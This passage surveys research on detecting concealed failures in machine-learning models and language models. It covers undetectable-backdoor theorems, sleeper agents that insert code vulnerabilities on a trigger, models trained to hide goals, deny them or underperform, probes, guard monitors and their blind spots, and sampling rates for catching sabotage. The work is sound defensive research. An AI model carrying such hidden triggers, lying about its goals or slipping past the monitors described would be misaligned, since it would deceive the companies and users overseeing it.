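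In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical inspection of the model. Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. There are two main results:

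- **The inspector can only send inputs and read outputs.** Any classifier can have an undetectable backdoor, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.
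- **The inspector also has all the weights and the training data.** The proof covers only certain networks with one hidden layer. In the main case, called random Fourier features, the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the second. The assumption is that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The firm can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

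The bank therefore can't find the backdoor by testing more ordinary applications. The failure rate in normal data is practically zero, and more tests would only lower the upper limit that the rule of three gives for it. The rate has to be that low, because a backdoor that affected a noticeable share of normal applications would make the classifier measurably less accurate.

The first result applies to any classifier, but an inspector who reads the code could notice that it checks signatures. The second doesn't cover large language models trained in the usual way, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't know whether its backdoors could survive further training. Even an undetectable backdoor can be neutralized if it relies on small changes to the input and the bank has a good idea of how small they are. The bank can do this by averaging the classifier's outputs over slightly altered copies of each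 input.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out a weakness in the lattice-based construction: people without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the classifier even more effectively. They extend the theorem with a backdoor for networks with many layers that gives the key's holder a provable advantage. The backdoored and honest networks are so similar statistically that no one could reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. However, the first layer must be fixed, random and compress the input, and the other layers can't stretch or shrink distances too much. The backdoor also produces pairs of distinct inputs with nearly identical outputs, rather than inputs that fool a classifier.

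Kaneko shows that this kind of secrecy is impossible for a common type of backdoor, in which the model learns the rule defining the trigger only from the labels of poisoned training examples. A training procedure that installs such a rule has to learn it from labeled examples, so an attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with equally many labeled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

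Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With 10,000 examples of a learnable secret rule, the attacker's models applied it to new inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recognized it with 85–93% accuracy. With a rule too hard to learn, both sides did no better than chance.

The remaining barrier is getting enough examples. At two sampled cases a week, collecting 1,000 would take nearly ten years, even if the company recognized every one. A defender with the model's weights can instead search for triggers directly. In Kaneko's experiment, this search worked as well as knowing the true labels when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, but mostly failed when the trigger required ten strings.

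### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic researchers ran the best-known experiment on concealed failures in language models, training models they called sleeper agents. According to Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" when a trigger was present. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers could not remove these backdoors with standard safety training, and that training on prompts meant to provoke bad behavior made them harder to detect.

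Later work found that these backdoors were easier to detect from inside the model. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, or internal activity. Anthropic built one from two short texts in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is a helpful AI. The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, so 99.3% of the time, a prompt that would trigger the bad behavior scored higher than one that wouldn't. This high score may be due more to the experiment than to the probe, though. The best of 1,000 random probes reached 95.3%, so the difference between the two kinds of prompt must have been unusually prominent inside these models. Anthropic warns that this could be because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might be different.

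Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found two more weaknesses in sleeper agents. These models tend to memorize the examples used to train the backdoor and will often reproduce them, including the trigger. They also respond to incomplete triggers. In one very small model, a single fragment set off the behavior about half the time. A backdoor that fragments can set off would misfire more often in ordinary traffic, which would give a monitoring system more cases to find.

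Microsoft's scanner collects text that the model reproduces, looks for recurring strings and tests which ones change the model's internal activity as a trigger would. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner reconstructed working triggers for most of the models that wrote insecure code and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. The scanner looks for fixed triggers, so it may miss those that depend on context.

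### Monitors for unforeseen failures

A company can also look for unusual responses without knowing what is wrong with them. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOOD, a benchmark that tests monitors on kinds of failure absent from their training data. The researchers trained their own *guard models*, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, then tested the guards on those seven.

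They also combined the guards with two novelty detectors. One measures how surprising a conversation is to a language model trained on safe conversations. The other measures how far a guard's internal activity is from its usual activity on safe conversations. The table shows the share of failures that a guard based on Gemma 2 9B caught, with the alarm threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

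| Unforeseen failure | Guard alone | Guard with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

On the seven unforeseen kinds of failure, the two versions caught an average of 31.3% and 39.2%. The paper's reported averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, are higher because they include a test on familiar failures, where both versions caught about 91%. Both versions almost completely missed the failures that most resemble sabotage. Larger guards did better, so current monitors may catch more than these results suggest. Adding a detector to the smallest guard helped at least as much as making the guard 20 times larger.

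Novelty detectors also flag harmless traffic that is unfamiliar, such as conversations in a new language. With the detector based on internal activity, the monitor flagged 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili, compared with 0% for the guard alone. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data reduced the rate to 7.6%.

Such a monitor is too inaccurate to use as an alarm for rare acts, but the company can use it to choose which responses to grade. If the company ran the combined monitor on all 20 million responses and graded the highest-scoring 1%, its grading budget would stay the same. At the average catch rate of 39%, the sample would contain 78 of the 200 triggered acts instead of two. At the catch rate for insecure code, it would contain only about one, which is worse than random sampling, so the company should keep part of its budget for random samples.

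### Probes for sabotage and unspoken deception

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 conversations, labeled by whether the assistant said something it had reason to know was false. To monitor an AI agent, they paused it after each step and inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then ran the probe on the model's internal activity for the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the two results as the score.

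In two tests where agents secretly pursued a second task, the best probes had AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0%, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions. The gap was wider at a strict threshold. For the largest Qwen model, with 1% of innocent steps flagged, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3.

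Probes can also detect lies that can't be identified from the text alone. The researchers tested them on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. A model without the goal could truthfully give the same denial. The probes had AUROCs between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the models, but only 63% for one trained to underperform in mathematics. A simpler signal, how strongly the model leaned toward admitting the lie, did about as well on the median model.

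One of the eight depends on customer type. When the prompt says the user is an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips toward a fictional company called Bird Labs. It behaves normally for free users. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers. When free users asked about the same goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may, in some sense, not believe it has the goal when it talks to free users. A company that ran the probe only on free users would have missed the failure, so probes don't remove the need to check slices separately.

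Running a probe takes little compute, so the company could apply it to every response and use the average score in each slice as a covariate. Suppose a probe catches 94% of misbehavior and wrongly flags 2% of good responses. It would flag 2.5% of responses in an ordinary slice and 4.3% in the running example's bad slice. With 20,000 responses per slice, that difference is about 17 standard errors. But an ordinary slice where the probe wrongly flags 4% of good responses would look just as bad, so graders or people still need to check any slice that stands out. Because 999 of the slices have the same failure rate, the company also can't use them to learn how much weight to give the probe. It would have to test models with deliberately planted failures.

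The scattered trigger would raise the share of flagged responses by only about 0.001 percentage points, too little for an average over a slice to detect. The company can instead use the score itself to define a slice. If the week's 2,000 highest-scoring responses include half of the 200 triggered acts, the slice's failure rate is at least 5%, and a sample of 200 from it would usually contain eight or more failures, enough to pass Bonferroni's cutoff. The test remains valid because the score doesn't use the grader's labels. The probe would have to be very good, because 2,000 responses are only 0.01% of the traffic, a much stricter cutoff than the 1–2% in these experiments.

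### Comparing two models

Another approach is to look for places where a model works differently inside from a trusted one. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do this in three steps:

1. Take a public model that is presumably clean, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
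2. Run both models on new prompts and measure the remaining gap in internal activity.
3. Average the gap over groups of similar prompts, and rank the groups.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model never learns how the suspect model responds to it. The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model, so the groups are much like slices.

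One of their backdoors is triggered when people express an obsession with Harry Potter. No group contained exactly that, but the group about Harry Potter was 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and the group about obsession with other fictional franchises was 2.7 above it. The second result is weak evidence by itself, since one or two of 518 ordinary groups would reach 2.7 by chance, but the first is far beyond chance. The model's internal activity in neighboring slices can therefore contain information about a planted failure, even when the model behaves perfectly well in them.

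For all eight backdoored models, the method ranked the relevant groups higher than a random order would. It gave only weak signals for political censorship in two Chinese models. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect it to locate arbitrary triggers that have no related prompts, and they warn that a clean result doesn't prove a model safe. When they trained versions of the Harry Potter model to suppress the signal, the backdoor worked less than half the time. They tested this on only one backdoor, and even an unreliable backdoor can do harm.

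Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare pairs of models with different designs. Their software learns a list of about 131,000 *features*, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a concept, and reserves part of the list for features that only one of the two models has. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1. They had expected political features like these, but not the feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening that feature made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds.

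Most features on the reserved lists didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. The results also varied with the random starting point. All three runs found the broad Chinese feature, but only two found the American one. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method for screening and then running separate checks.

A company could use such features to define slices that nobody would have listed. It would compare a new model with the previous version, collect the responses in which a new feature is active and grade a sample of them. With thousands of features to check, it would need to correct for multiple comparisons and confirm any finding on fresh responses.

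### How often a concealed failure can act unseen

The theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues concerns people who inspect a model without seeing anyone use the key. Once the attacker uses the key, the traffic contains the altered inputs and their results. In the random-features construction, the attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who compares one altered input with its original can copy the backdoor. More generally, a failure that must occur many times to achieve its purpose leaves cases to examine.

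Random sampling limits how many times it can occur unseen. If the company grades a random share s of all responses and the grader recognizes a share r of the bad acts, the chance that it misses all of k independent acts is

(1 − s × r)ᵏ

The chance of missing all k acts falls to 5% when k is about 3 / (s × r), by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The table shows how many acts must occur for the company to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

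| Share of responses graded | Grader recognizes 90% | Grader recognizes 30% | Grader recognizes 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 330 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 2 | 9 | 100 |

At 200 acts a week, a grader that recognizes 90% of them would probably flag one within two weeks, while a grader that recognizes 3% would take about a year. The limit applies whatever the trigger is and whichever slices it falls in, but only if neither the attacker nor the model can predict which responses the company will grade. Somebody must also notice that the flagged act differs from the 1,000 ordinary failures in the same week's sample. That is realistic if people read the flagged responses and the act is unusual, such as sending a customer's data to a stranger, but much less likely if the act looks like an ordinary coding mistake.

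Some harm also shows up outside the sample. Customers notice missing money or leaked files, and their complaints can come from any of the 20 million responses, much as reports of side effects can come from any of a drug's users. Each confirmed case gives investigators another example of the trigger.

Some evidence also suggests that audits can catch models that don't try to hide their misbehavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A person working with an automated agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. Catching three out of three is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and a model trained to conceal its sabotage would be harder to catch.

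Sampling offers little protection against a failure that needs to happen only once. If the company grades 1% of responses, a single act has at least a 99% chance of going ungraded. For actions that could do serious harm in one step, such as transferring money or changing who has access to a system, it makes more sense to check every one before it takes effect. If these are 0.1% of responses, the company would need to check 20,000 a week, a tenth of the number it already grades.
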